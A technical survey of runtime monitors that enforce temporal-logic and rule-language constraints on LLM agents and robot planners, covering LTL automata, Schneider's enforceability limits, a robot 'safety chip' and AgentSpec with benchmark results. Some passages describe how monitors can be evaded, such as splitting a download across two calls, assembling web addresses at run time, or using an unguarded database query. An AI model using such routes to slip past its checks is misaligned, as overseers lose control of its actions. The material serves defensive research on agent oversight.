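# Temporal-logic and rule-language runtime enforcement for LLM agents

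## Tool-call traces, temporal rules and what a monitor can decide

Runtime enforcement is a technique from computer security and formal methods. A separate program, the monitor, watches another program run and intervenes before it takes an action that would break a rule. Firewalls and operating-system access checks work this way. Since 2024, researchers and vendors have applied it to LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks by calling software functions, such as looking up a customer, opening an order or issuing a refund. The rules covered here are temporal, meaning they constrain the order, presence or absence of actions over a run. Developers write them in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", or in small rule languages built for agents.

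Some harm comes only from the sequence of an agent's tool calls. A customer-service agent needs to look up customers and open their orders, but if it opens an order before establishing who is asking, a stranger may learn someone else's address and purchases.

### The agent loop and its trace

A language model by itself only produces text. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the rest of an agent into a tool runner, which executes functions and holds their data, and a runtime, which carries text back and forth. The runtime sends the model the conversation so far, and the model writes either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If it writes a tool call, the runtime extracts the name and arguments, the tool runner executes the function, and the runtime appends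 the result to the conversation. The loop repeats with the longer conversation until the model writes an answer with no tool call.

The trace is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each call's function name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. Kamath and colleagues also record selected values from the tools' own data just before the call. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a broader record, a chain of states and actions, because its agents include robots and self-driving cars and its rules can react to changes in the surroundings. In all three designs, the monitor sits between the model's text and the tool runner, so it can examine a call before it runs.

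The simplest check at that point is an allowlist, which passes or blocks each call based on its name and perhaps its arguments. Suppose the agent proposes to open order 88 in two separate runs, but has identified the customer in only one of them. The two proposals are identical, so any check that uses only the proposal must either pass both, which leaks data, or block both, which stops the agent from doing its job. A tool could keep its own record of who has logged in and refuse calls on that basis, but this is still a check on history, and it helps only a developer who can change the tool.

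A second language model that judges the agent has access to the conversation, but it can still miss a violation. Kamath and colleagues report a case from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, in which a customer asked to return a digital camera and the agent opened the order without identifying her. This happened even though DynaGuard, a language model that compares an agent's output with a written policy, was checking the agent.

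### From a sentence to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced into computer science in 1977, describes sequences of events. Its basic statements are true or false of a single event, such as "this call opens an order". Four operators then refer to later positions. On a finite trace, and from any given position:

- G p (always) holds if p is true of the present event and of every later one up to the end.
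- F p (eventually) holds if p is true of the present event or of some later one.
- X p (next) holds if there is a next event and p is true of it. At the last event X p is false.
- p U q (until) holds if q is true now or at some later event, and p is true of every event before that.

Write *open* for a call that opens an order and *identify* for an identification call that succeeded. The rule "identify the user before opening an order" becomes

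(¬open U identify) ∨ G ¬open

The left half means that no order is open until an identification has taken place. It would be too strict on its own because U requires the identification to happen eventually, and a customer who only asks about the shop's return policy never needs to identify herself. The right half therefore allows any run that opens no order. Logicians call the whole pattern "weak until".

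A monitor can check this formula while the agent runs by working out, after each event, what the rest of the trace must satisfy. After a successful identification, the rest of the trace can be anything. After an opening with no prior identification, no continuation can make the formula true. Any other event leaves the requirement unchanged. This gives an automaton with two states, "unidentified" and "identified". It starts in "unidentified" and moves to "identified" after a successful identification, then stays there and accepts every call. The "unidentified" state has no transition for opening an order, so the automaton rejects that call.

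Here it runs on two traces of four calls:

| | Good trace | State afterwards | Bad trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search products: list | unidentified | search products: list | unidentified |
| 2 | find user by email: user 17 | identified | find user by email: "not found" | unidentified |
| 3 | open order 88: details | identified | open order 88: details | rejected |
| 4 | return order 88: done | identified | find user by email: user 17 | rejected |

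In the bad trace, the agent called the identification function before it opened the order, but the call failed, so the automaton must check each call's result as well as its name. Before a call executes, the monitor checks whether the automaton has a transition for it. After the call executes, the monitor uses the result to choose the next state. The fourth call of the bad trace succeeds but does not undo the violation, since the order details are already in the conversation. The table shows a monitor that only observes. An enforcing monitor would have blocked call 3, and the agent could then have identified the customer and opened the order without breaking the rule.

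### Rules that need variables

Suppose the customer identifies herself as user 17 and asks for order 91, which belongs to user 23. The automaton is in the state "identified", so it allows the call. The policy was surely meant to require that the identified user own the order, but plain LTL can express that only with a separate formula for every order and its owner. These formulas can't all be written in advance if the shop takes new orders while the agent runs.

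First-order temporal logic adds variables. With *open(o)* for a call that opens order *o* and *identify(u)* for an identification that returned user *u*, the stricter rule is

for every order o: (¬open(o) U identify(owner(o))) ∨ G ¬open(o)

The stricter rule has the same form as the simpler one, but its monitor needs more than two states. The monitor has to record which users the agent has identified, and it lets the agent open an order only if the order's owner is among them. One identification was enough to satisfy the simpler rule for the rest of the run, but the stricter rule has to be checked until the run ends because the next call may concern another order.

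The trace may not include the owner of order 91. Kamath and colleagues fetch such facts from the database just before the call, using read-only functions supplied by the tools' developers. Their method assumes that no other process changes the data between the fetch and the call. Elkoussy and Perez take the values for their variables from the trace and its statistics. Their monitor collects a finite list of values, such as all the files that the agent has read, and checks the formula for each one.

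### What a prefix can refute

A monitor meant to prevent harm has only a prefix to work from, the part of the trace that exists so far. That is enough to detect violations of the identification rule, because once an order is open with nobody identified, every continuation of the prefix also violates the rule. A rule is a safety property if every violation can be detected from a prefix in this way.

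The rule "the agent closes every file it opens" can be written for one file as G (open → F close). It contains an eventuality, a requirement that something happen later. Once the agent opens the file, the formula is false on the trace so far. It becomes true when the agent closes the file, and false again if the agent reopens it. A monitor that evaluated the formula on each prefix and blocked any call that made it false would never let the agent open a file. The monitor must instead check whether some continuation of the trace satisfies the rule. While the run goes on, such a continuation always exists because the agent can still close the file, so the monitor can never block a call under this rule.

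Both agent systems with a formal definition use this question. Kamath and colleagues count a trace as compliant if at least one continuation satisfies the specification. They rejected the stricter test, that all continuations satisfy it, because a bad continuation may never happen. Elkoussy and Perez call a constraint enforceable if it has a "bad prefix", one that no continuation can rescue, and they check pure eventualities only on the finished trace. Their condition is somewhat loose. For example, "Identify before opening, and log the contact before the end" qualifies because it has bad prefixes, but a missing log entry can be detected only when the run is over.

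Variables make the question about continuations harder. No algorithm can answer it for every formula of first-order temporal logic, so a practical system must restrict the language or accept inconclusive answers. Elkoussy and Perez restrict it by using finite lists. Kamath and colleagues pass the formula to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a formula over numbers, strings and other data can be true. They discard the proposed call unless the solver finds that the formula can be true.

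A monitor can use the end of a run as an event. Kamath and colleagues add an end marker to the trace and ask the solver whether the run may end there; if an opened file is still open, the run ends with an error status. This check detects the open file but doesn't close it, and it works only if the run ends in an orderly way rather than by crashing. A developer can also turn an eventuality into a safety property by adding a limit. For example, the rule "Close the file within ten calls" has a bad prefix in which the file is opened and then followed by ten calls that don't close it.

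### Which rules a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that observes a program's steps and can do nothing but stop the program can enforce only safety properties. The proof uses three constraints on what such a monitor can enforce. First, the monitor observes one run at a time, so whether a run is acceptable must depend on that run alone. This excludes information-flow policies, because a leak shows only when one compares a run with other possible runs. Second, the monitor has no information about the future and the program might halt at any moment, so the monitor must reject an unacceptable prefix even if later steps would have corrected it. Third, the monitor must reject after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets all three constraints is a safety property.

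Schneider illustrates a sequence rule with "no message may leave after a file read". Its two-state automaton mirrors the one above, starting out permissive and becoming strict. In another of his examples, a monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it cannot guarantee delivery because the seller can stop acting. Basin et al. (2012), who refine Schneider's setting, name access control based on past actions as a typical enforceable policy. The identification rule is a policy of this kind.

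However, a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. It cannot enforce "Nobody waits longer than a minute for this resource", because it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit counts execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program, which then takes no more steps. It can also enforce the ten-call limit on an open file by ending the run before the tenth call, which satisfies the rule but leaves the file open.

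Schneider also noted that enforcement works only if the monitor can stop the program, the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and the monitor receives every relevant step. For agents, the last condition looks the hardest to meet in practice. For example, a rule about the function that opens orders does not cover an agent that reads the order table through a general database query or a command line. Schneider made the same point about sending messages. A system may offer many ways to send one, some deep inside the system, and the definition of "send" has to include them all.

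Monitors with more powers can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They required a monitor to be sound (its output always obeys the rule) and transparent (a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning). An edit automaton can hold actions back while reporting success to the program, then release them all once the sequence is valid. This lets it enforce some eventualities, such as the rule that a run which does anything must eventually perform an audit.

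The file rule shows a limit of the technique. With one file, the rule is satisfied each time the program closes it, and the monitor can then release the actions it has held. With two, a program that never terminates can always open one file before it closes the other. It eventually closes every file it opens, but after the first opening at least one file is always open, so the monitor would hold the program's actions forever. Ligatti and colleagues also note that this obstacle disappears when all runs are finite; edit automata can then enforce any decidable rule that an empty run satisfies.

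Most agent runs are finite, so in theory this is good news for agents, but holding calls back is difficult in practice. Ligatti and colleagues concede that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, because the reply comes from outside. The same problem arises at nearly every step of an agent run. For example, the model needs the details of order 88 to write its next call, and a monitor that has withheld the call that opens the order has no details to give. Delay is therefore realistic mainly for calls whose results aren't needed yet.

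*Synthesizing Enforcement Monitors wrt. the Safety-Progress Classification of Properties* systematically extends the range of rules a monitor can enforce. It gives the monitor a memory for storing actions and shows how to construct such a monitor automatically for four classes of rule: safety, guarantee (something happens at least once), obligation (combinations of those two) and response (something happens again and again). In *Runtime Enforcement Monitors*, Falcone, Mounier and colleagues (2011) present a kind of enforcement monitor that they say is easier to implement and covers the earlier mechanisms. In *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier consider separately which rules a monitor can check and which it can enforce. This distinction is useful for agents because a rule that is unsuitable for blocking actions may still be useful for scoring a finished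 trace.

### Responses to a violation

When the agent proposes to open order 88 and has identified nobody, the monitor has several options:

- Block the call. The tool runner never receives it, and the order stays closed.
- Warn. The monitor writes a log entry and the call goes ahead.
- Ask a human. Wang and colleagues let a rule pause the agent until the user has inspected the action and confirmed it.
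- Substitute an action. The monitor runs a predefined action instead, for instance one that asks the customer for her email address.
- Have the model try again. Kamath and colleagues discard the call and have the model generate another, which the monitor checks in turn.
- End the run, as Schneider's monitors do.

Designers combine these options, and a block usually comes with an error message so that the model can correct itself. Schneider found that notifying a program instead of stopping it does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies, but a notification does give an agent a chance to finish its task. The options differ in how much they guarantee. A warning prevents nothing, and a human can approve the wrong call. Wang and colleagues also offer a self-examination step, in which a language model reviews the situation and picks the next action, so the outcome again depends on a model's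 judgement.

Stopping a run can also be unsafe. Elkoussy and Perez point out that a monitor that ends a run partway through a multi-step transaction can leave the system in an inconsistent state. For example, a shop's agent may have registered a return but not yet issued the refund when the monitor ends the run because of a rule about a later call, leaving the customer with neither the camera nor the money.

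## Temporal logic on robot plans: Yang and colleagues, 2024

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and first tests of an early household-robot controller that put a temporal-logic monitor between a language model and its actions. Yang and colleagues presented the final version at a robotics conference in May 2024. Every language-model step used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results come from a model that is now more than three years old.

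Robotics groups had by then begun using language models as planners. The model turns an instruction such as "put salmon in the fridge" into steps like "walk to kitchen" and "grab salmon", and the robot carries out each step with a ready-made skill. Yang and colleagues argued that this work had focused on what a robot should do and neglected what it must not do. They called their module a safety chip because a developer can plug it into an existing planner.

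### From an English sentence to a formula

A person writes each constraint in English, for example "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book". GPT-4 first picks out the phrases that name things, here "coffee machine" and "book". The software matches each phrase to the nearest object in a fixed list by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. GPT-4 then translates the sentence with letters in place of the objects, following about twenty worked examples in its prompt, and the software puts the objects back. The result is

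¬is_grabbed(book) W is_switchedon(coffee_machine)

W is the "weak until" operator from the identification rule, so a robot that never picks up the book also complies. The system translates each constraint separately, joins the formulas with "and", and compiles the result into one automaton.

Before that, a person who knows LTL has to check each formula. Yang and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that verifying a formula is easier than writing one, even for experts. In their experiments, LTL experts wrote the English sentences and checked the translations.

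The choice between U and W can matter in this check. The paper's illustration uses U to translate "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", while the examples in the translation prompt use W for sentences of the same form. According to the documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic, a monitor that examined only prefixes would treat the two alike. Yang and colleagues' monitor also checks how a run ends, so with U it would not let the robot finish any task until the fish was in the fridge, even if the robot never picked up the pie.

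### The coffee-machine rule in a run

In one test, the robot had to move a book from the bedside table to the bookshelf under ten constraints. The accompanying table covers only the coffee-machine rule. The rule's automaton starts in a state called "locked" here and moves to "free" once the machine has been on.

| Proposed action | State before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| walk to bookshelf | locked | allowed |
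| walk to bedside table | locked | allowed |
| find book | locked | allowed |
| grab book | locked | pruned |
| walk to coffee machine | locked | allowed |
| touch coffee machine | locked | allowed, state becomes free |
| walk to bedside table | free | allowed |
| grab book | free | allowed |

Before each step, the monitor determines which basic statements the step would make true. Grabbing the book would make "is_grabbed(book)" true while "is_switchedon(coffee_machine)" is still false. The "locked" state has no transition for that combination, so the monitor prunes the action from the plan before the robot moves.

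GPT-4 then explains the violation in response to a second prompt, which contains the ten constraints in English, the actions so far, the pruned action and the truth values before and after each step. The software appends the explanation to the planner's prompt as an error message, and the planner continues from the last valid step. Yang and colleagues left the verdict to the automaton alone because they considered language models too unreliable for it.

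Yang and colleagues added the explanation because pruning alone gives the planner no new information, so it is likely to propose something similar again. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) later found similar evidence in software agents. In *MENTOR*, they compared their own monitor, which suggests a permitted next call, with three other guards. Agents under the other guards often kept repeating blocked calls, which Anand and colleagues attributed to the lack of guidance.

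In the log of the book task, the robot only touched the coffee machine, yet the monitor then let it take the book, even though the planner's list of actions includes both "switch on" and "touch". Presumably the function that decides whether the machine is on counted a touch as enough. Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes "perfect truth value functions", which includes handling details like this correctly.

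The monitor also tracks what happens during an action. On its way from the bookshelf to the bedside table, the robot passed the lamp and went through the hallway. The constraints required it to visit the television later because it had passed the lamp, and to visit both the television and a statue because it had entered the hallway. Another constraint required it to put the mail on the office table after the book was on the shelf. When the planner wrote "DONE" after the robot shelved the book, the monitor rejected it because the robot had not yet visited the television or moved the mail. The planner dealt with both and wrote "DONE" again. The monitor rejected this too because the robot had not visited the statue, and the run ended only after it had done so.

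These refusals apply the test for eventualities described earlier. An accepting state of the automaton must stay reachable during the run, and the run may end only in an accepting state. Under the rule "if you switch on A, you have to switch it off later", the monitor would therefore let the planner leave a stove on until it tried to end the run. *RoboSafe* (2025), a guardrail for household agents, instead requires the corrective action within a set number of steps and inserts it into the plan when it detects the hazard.

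The automaton also encodes only the rules, not the floor plan. One of the ten constraints allowed at most three visits to the hallway. Suppose the robot has used all three and still has to visit a room beyond the hallway. The automaton still has a path to an accepting state, but the robot can't follow it without entering the hallway a fourth time. The test Yang and colleagues describe would not catch this in advance.

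### Results in simulation

The first experiments ran in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks. Yang and colleagues chose 20 tasks from two simulated homes and wrote five constraints for each, all of which the agent could satisfy while completing the task. To keep the planning easy, they included in each prompt a worked example with the exact sequence of actions needed, and only the wording of the goal differed.

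In the "Four Room" set, the constraints concerned only the order and number of visits to four rooms. The "Mobile Manipulation" set added statements about objects, such as whether something is open, switched on or inside something else. Each home had about 105 objects. Yang and colleagues applied one to five constraints at a time and compared three agents: the base model with no information about the constraints, an agent with the constraints in its prompt in English, and the base model with the safety chip. The success rate is the share of runs that reached the goal, and the safety rate is the share that never broke a constraint.

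| Agent | Four Room: success | Four Room: safety | Manipulation: success | Manipulation: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| English constraints in prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Same, with wording from experts' verified formulas | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

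The design almost guarantees the 100% safety rate, because the simulator supplied the true state of every object, so a monitor with the right formula could not miss a violation. The 98% success rate is more informative, since the monitor could have achieved perfect safety by blocking so many actions that the robot never finished its task.

The results with unchecked formulas show what the experts contributed. In the Four Room set, 16% of the runs were unsafe and 24% failed. The monitor worked correctly but enforced the wrong rules, even though people fluent in LTL had written the English constraints. A homeowner's sentences would probably be harder to translate. Four Room is the simpler set, so its worse results are a little surprising. One possible reason is that its example constraints include more limits on the number of visits. LTL has no counter, so the hallway appears 13 times in the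 formula for "you can visit hallway at most three times".

The GPT-4 agent with constraints in its prompt still violated them in about four runs out of ten. Ambiguous English was evidently not the main cause. When the experts reworded the constraints to match the verified formulas, the safety rate fell by two points in one set and rose by six in the other. The gap between this agent and the safety chip was widest with many constraints.

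The comparison doesn't separate the effect of pruning from that of explanation, because no agent in the simulation had pruning without explanations. The safety-chip agent had its unsafe steps removed and received a reason and another attempt, while the agent with English constraints received none of these. In an earlier workshop version with five tasks, Yang and colleagues reported that runs with the monitor failed only when the model never produced a safe action, because of its own faulty reasoning or a poor explanation. The explanations can therefore affect whether the robot finishes its task, but not whether the monitor stops an unsafe step.

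### Results on a physical robot

Yang and colleagues then ran tests on a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot in an indoor space with 23 objects and landmarks. They defined two tasks with ten constraints each and added the constraints progressively. They ran each task twice per setting. To test planning alone, they assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures.

One baseline was again the agent with English constraints in its prompt. The other was Code as Policies, in which the language model writes a Python program for the whole task. The agent with the safety chip was safe in 100% of runs and succeeded in 98%. The agent with English constraints also succeeded in 98% but was safe in only 34%. Code as Policies succeeded in 53% and was safe in 55%.

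The baselines were much less safe when there were more constraints. The agent with English constraints was safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five constraints, but in none with more than five. Code as Policies fell from 70% to 40%, though it was at a disadvantage because it had no feedback during the run. The sample was small, with only two tasks, but a fall from 75% to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

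Three further tests used constraints that contradicted the task. Both baselines tried to complete the task and broke the constraints. The robot with the safety chip abandoned the task without entering an unsafe state. An operator would probably want this behaviour, which follows from the monitor's test because no permitted sequence of actions leads to the goal.

Newer models would presumably do better with ten English constraints than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the weakness has not disappeared. Anand and colleagues gave written procedures from four domains to two small commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Without a monitor, the models complied in all five runs on 21% to 64% of tasks, depending on the model and domain. With feedback from the monitor, they did so on 26% to 77%. These figures are not directly comparable with those above, because the measure is stricter than a safety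 rate and the agents called software tools instead of moving a robot.

### Why the robot was an easier case

The planner could choose from 11 actions, such as walk, grab, open and switch on. The formulas used seven predicates, five about one object and two about a pair. With 23 objects and landmarks, this gives at most 5 × 23 + 2 × 23 × 22 = 1,127 basic statements. The ten constraints of the book task used only twelve of them. Plain LTL is enough when a developer can list every statement in advance.

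An agent that calls software tools has no such list. The shop's orders were one example, and arguments can also be email texts, database queries or prices. One of Anand and colleagues' rules for booking business trips requires a distance check first, and a check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't count for Toronto to Montreal. Another allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. Anand and colleagues add an SMT solver to handle such conditions on arguments.

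The robot's monitor also had reliable information about the present state and could predict the next one. The simulator or the robot's stored map showed where objects were, and a model of the house showed which places the robot would pass on its way. *SAGE* (2026) uses the same kind of knowledge to check whether a robot's step is physically possible, such as whether a container is open before the robot puts something into it. Across four language models and 38 tasks, its monitor blocked 206 impossible steps before the robot attempted them. The result of a tool call is often harder to predict, because it may be free text that exists only after the call has run. Anand and colleagues use a second language model to sort such text into fixed categories, which brings back some of the uncertainty the formal monitor was meant to remove.

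Tool calls are easier to monitor than robots in one respect, because the trace records exactly which function the agent called and with which arguments, whereas a robot outside the laboratory has to perceive whether the coffee machine is on. Elkoussy and Perez, who cite the robot system as a predecessor, write their constraints directly over tool names and typed arguments, so they don't have to translate from English or match phrases to objects.

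In both settings, someone still has to think of the right rules. *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025), which names the safety chip among earlier methods, objects that LTL constraints require someone to list every safety condition beforehand. The monitor allows anything the constraints don't forbid, and the ten constraints in the book task, for example, don't mention people.

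## AgentSpec: rules made of a trigger, a check and a response

AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang and colleagues, uses ordinary Python functions to check each proposed action, including whatever its arguments contain. Developers therefore don't need to list every basic statement about the environment in advance, as Yang and colleagues could for a house before the robot moved. Wang and colleagues released a preprint in 2025 and presented the work at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026. They tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code, a simulated household robot and a self-driving system. The language has no temporal operators, so a developer who wants a rule about the order of actions has to program the ordering check by hand.

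### The language

An AgentSpec program is a list of rules. Each rule has a name, one trigger, any number of checks and at least one response.

The trigger is the event at which the monitor evaluates the rule. Three triggers work for any agent:

- *state_change* occurs when the agent's present state differs from the previous one.
- *before_action* occurs when the agent has chosen an action but hasn't yet carried it out.
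- *agent_finish* occurs when the agent ends its task.

Developers can add triggers for their own field, such as a particular action ("pour") or a change in the surroundings ("rain started").

A check is a predicate, such as whether a command is destructive or whether an obstacle is within a given distance. An exclamation mark negates a predicate. A rule applies only if all its checks are true. The grammar has no "or", but a developer who needs one can write a second rule or put both alternatives inside a single predicate. A rule with no checks applies whenever its trigger occurs.

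The grammar offers four general responses:

- *user_inspection* pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses the action.
- *llm_self_examine* informs the model that it has broken the rule and has it plan a corrective action.
- *invoke_action* runs an action that the developer has specified.
- *stop* ends the run.

Wang and colleagues call a rule "violated" when its trigger occurs and all its checks are true. The checks therefore describe the dangerous situation. Someone used to LTL constraints, which describe acceptable traces, has to write the condition the other way round.

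### The money-transfer rule

The introductory example of Wang and colleagues is an assistant with access to a bank account. The user wants to confirm any payment that goes to someone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose the user tells the assistant to send $100 to Bob, who is her son. The model plans a "Transfer" action, which matches the trigger, so the monitor evaluates the check before any money moves. Because Bob is family, the negated predicate is false, and the transfer goes ahead without asking the user. If Bob is a new employee instead, the negated predicate is true, and the monitor pauses the agent so the user can approve or refuse the payment. In the formal definition, a refusal replaces the transfer with the action that ends the task.

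The rule is short because the function "is_to_family_member" handles the difficult check. If it compared only first names, it would let through the payment to the employee, which the rule is meant to prevent. The function needs an account number or another reliable identifier, and a list of the user's relatives from a source outside the tool call.

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a widely used library for agents. LangChain runs the agent loop through a function called "iter_next_step", and AgentSpec intercepts that function at three points: before an action runs, after the action produces a result, and when the agent finishes. The developer writes the rules and the Python code for the predicates and any special responses, but doesn't have to change the agent's logic. The same approach should work in other libraries with a comparable function. Wang and colleagues give the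 example of Microsoft's AutoGen, where AgentSpec would intercept the function that handles tool calls.

Under the formal definition, the self-examination response has the agent carry out the model's corrective action without first checking it against the rules. Kamath and colleagues' monitor, by contrast, checks every retry. Wang and colleagues write that the system re-evaluates the situation after each action, but by then a harmful correction would already have taken effect.

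### How temporal the rules are

In the notation of the earlier sections, every AgentSpec rule that guards an action has the form

G (trigger ∧ check₁ ∧ … ∧ checkₙ → response)

The only temporal operator in an AgentSpec rule is an implicit "always" at the front. The rest of the rule concerns the present event. The *state_change* trigger compares two consecutive states, but the grammar has no way to express "before", "until" or "since".

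The identification rule from the shop example can still take this form:

```
rule @identify_before_opening
trigger open_order
check !customer_identified
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

All the history checking now happens inside the function "customer_identified", which has to search the trace for an earlier successful identification. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a predicate can do this. Their formal definition makes each predicate a function of the user's instruction and the trajectory (the sequence of states and actions so far). A few lines later, they write that a predicate for an action event needs only the current state and the proposed action.

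The difference matters because Wang and colleagues' model derives an agent's current state from the latest observation. If the customer identified herself three steps ago and no later observation repeats this, the current state doesn't contain it, and the identification rule can't work. The implementation appears to follow the broader definition, because when they had a language model write predicates, they specified Python functions that take the user's input and the whole trajectory so far.

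Even a rule that seems to concern one action can depend on earlier ones. In one test case, the household robot plans to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. The last step doesn't specify a target, so to decide whether pouring is safe, the predicate has to use the current state or the previous step to determine that the robot is at the laptop.

A Python predicate can read the whole trajectory, so it can do things that plain LTL can't, such as count calls, or look up the owner of order 91 and compare it with the identified customer. But it only returns true or false for the current event. The monitor can't analyse the function, as it can a formula, to find out whether the run can still satisfy the rule or whether two rules contradict each other.

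Mistakes are also harder to spot, because the rule above looks the same whether or not its check function is correct. If "customer_identified" looked for the identification call but didn't check its result, it would return true even after a failed lookup, and the monitor would let the agent open the order.

AgentSpec's *agent_finish* trigger is useful for eventualities. A developer could write a rule that checks at the end of the task whether a file is still open and, if so, invokes the action that closes it. Kamath and colleagues' end marker would not close the file, but both approaches need the task to end normally.

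Kamath and colleagues object that monitors of this kind cannot express properties of the data behind the tools, such as who owns an order. AgentSpec's grammar has no construct for such properties, but a Python predicate could presumably query the database, and "is_to_family_member" already needs information of that sort. The developer would have to write the query and make sure that it changes nothing. When Kamath and colleagues used AgentSpec as a baseline on τ-bench, it raised the average compliance rate of open-weight models from 37.79% to 82.27%.

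### Tests on code

Wang and colleagues first tested hand-written rules on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky instructions for agents that run code. Its 25 categories range from deleting sensitive files to using a predictable random seed, and each has 30 cases. The agent was CodeAct, which acts by writing Python programs. Every rule therefore has the same trigger, a call to the Python interpreter, and the predicates have to detect the danger from the program's text.

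For each category, Wang and colleagues counted the programs the agent tried to run, the ones the rules flagged, and the flagged ones they let through as harmless after inspecting the code. The table groups their counts.

| Categories | Programs proposed | Flagged | Flagged but judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing default case; duplicate key | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Side-channel vulnerability | 25 | 3 | 0 |
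| Listing sensitive files; writing risky content; monitoring the system; unsafe deserialization | 63 | 58 | 58 |
| The other 18 categories | 276 | 272 | 0 |
| All 25 categories | 422 | 333 | 58 |

The agent didn't try to run any code in the remaining 328 of the 750 cases. These included every instruction to delete sensitive files, so the rule for that category remained untested.

Wang and colleagues claim that AgentSpec prevents unsafe executions in over 90% of cases, but 333 out of 422 is 79%. The two categories in the first row probably explain the difference. Their instructions ask for a program with a particular bug, but when Wang and colleagues read the programs, they found that the agent had left the bug out, so there was nothing for the rules to catch. Without those 58 programs, the rate is 333 out of 364, or 91.5%.

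Leaving them out is reasonable, but the same argument applies to the flagged programs that turned out to be harmless, of which there are, by coincidence, also 58. Removing these from both counts as well gives 275 out of 306, or 89.9%, which is close to the headline figure.

Most of the remaining misses are in the side-channel category, where a program leaks a secret indirectly, for instance through the time a password comparison takes. The rule flagged only 3 of these 25 programs. In the 18 categories of the fourth row, the rules missed four programs.

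The false positives, about one alarm in six, also came from only a few categories. In all four of them, the inspectors allowed every flagged program. The programs in the deserialization category used Python's "pickle" module to unpack a fixed piece of data and then printed it. This module can be dangerous with data from an untrusted source, but here the data was part of the program, so the rule evidently checked for the use of pickle rather than for harm.

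This rate is weak evidence about everyday use, because the code test contained only risky instructions. A programmer who gave the agent ordinary tasks might see far fewer alarms, or might have to approve every harmless use of "pickle". Wang and colleagues also inspected the code themselves in place of a user, probably more carefully than a user trying to get work done would. They examined each program's behaviour and possible effects, and they list predefined criteria and cross-checks between several authors among their precautions.

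The rules had a further advantage, since Wang and colleagues wrote them from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. To limit overfitting, they report using a tenth of the risky cases to develop rules and the rest to test them. However, the counts for the hand-written rules must include some of the development cases, because two of the categories in which the rules flagged programs show proposed programs for all 30 cases. The result shows that a developer who knows the kind of danger can usually write a rule for it. The test doesn't measure how well the same rules would do against dangers that nobody described beforehand.

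### What a check of the source code misses

One of the code rules checks whether the program requests a web address that isn't on a list of trusted sites and whether it writes to an output. If it does both, the user has to inspect the program. In the published example, the program downloads a page from an unlisted site and prints it.

These checks examine the source text but don't follow the data through the program. A program that downloads an untrusted page but prints only "done" would presumably still trigger the rule, while one that assembles the web address from fragments as it runs might escape it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that data-flow analysis, which traces where each value comes from and goes, could make detection more accurate, but they consider the simpler checks a sufficient start.

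The agent could also split the work between two calls. The first program downloads the page and saves it to a file, and the second reads the file and prints it. The second program contains no web request, so the monitor allows it if the predicates examine only the proposed program. To catch this, the predicate would need a record of which files came from untrusted sites. RedCode-Exec, as used here, doesn't test this, because Wang and colleagues counted at most one program per case.

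### Household robots and driving

The household tests used SafeAgentBench, a benchmark that includes risky tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, and safe counterparts, such as pouring it onto a houseplant. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out between 0% (liquid and spill damage) and 78.57% (breakage and dropping) of risky instructions, depending on the category. With hand-written rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories.

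The rule for pouring stops the run unless the target is on a list of objects that may get wet. This rule alone blocked 96 of the 250 risky cases. The list is a cautious design because the monitor also blocks pouring onto anything the developer forgot to include.

Rules can achieve a perfect score on risky tasks by forbidding too much. In a separate experiment, for example, OpenAI's o1 model wrote a rule that banned pouring altogether. The results on safe tasks are therefore better evidence for the hand-written rules. The agent completed 58.62% of safe tasks without AgentSpec and 54.26% with it, a loss of about one in thirteen of the tasks it could otherwise finish. Wang and colleagues consider this loss perhaps acceptable. The benchmark pairs similar actions with different targets, so the rules had to distinguish between targets to keep the loss this small.

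Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on driving with Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. They used eight scenarios in which the car had broken a traffic law, collided or got stuck. In one it had driven into a junction on a red light, and in another it had gone faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain. With AgentSpec, the car complied in every run of all eight scenarios.

The responses here change how the car drives instead of blocking single actions. The collision rule uses the *state_change* trigger and checks whether the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres. If it is, the monitor sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking in Apollo's planner. In two scenarios, the car stopped behind an obstacle and never reached its destination. Reaching the destination is an eventuality, which blocking actions can't enforce, but better planner settings can make it more likely.

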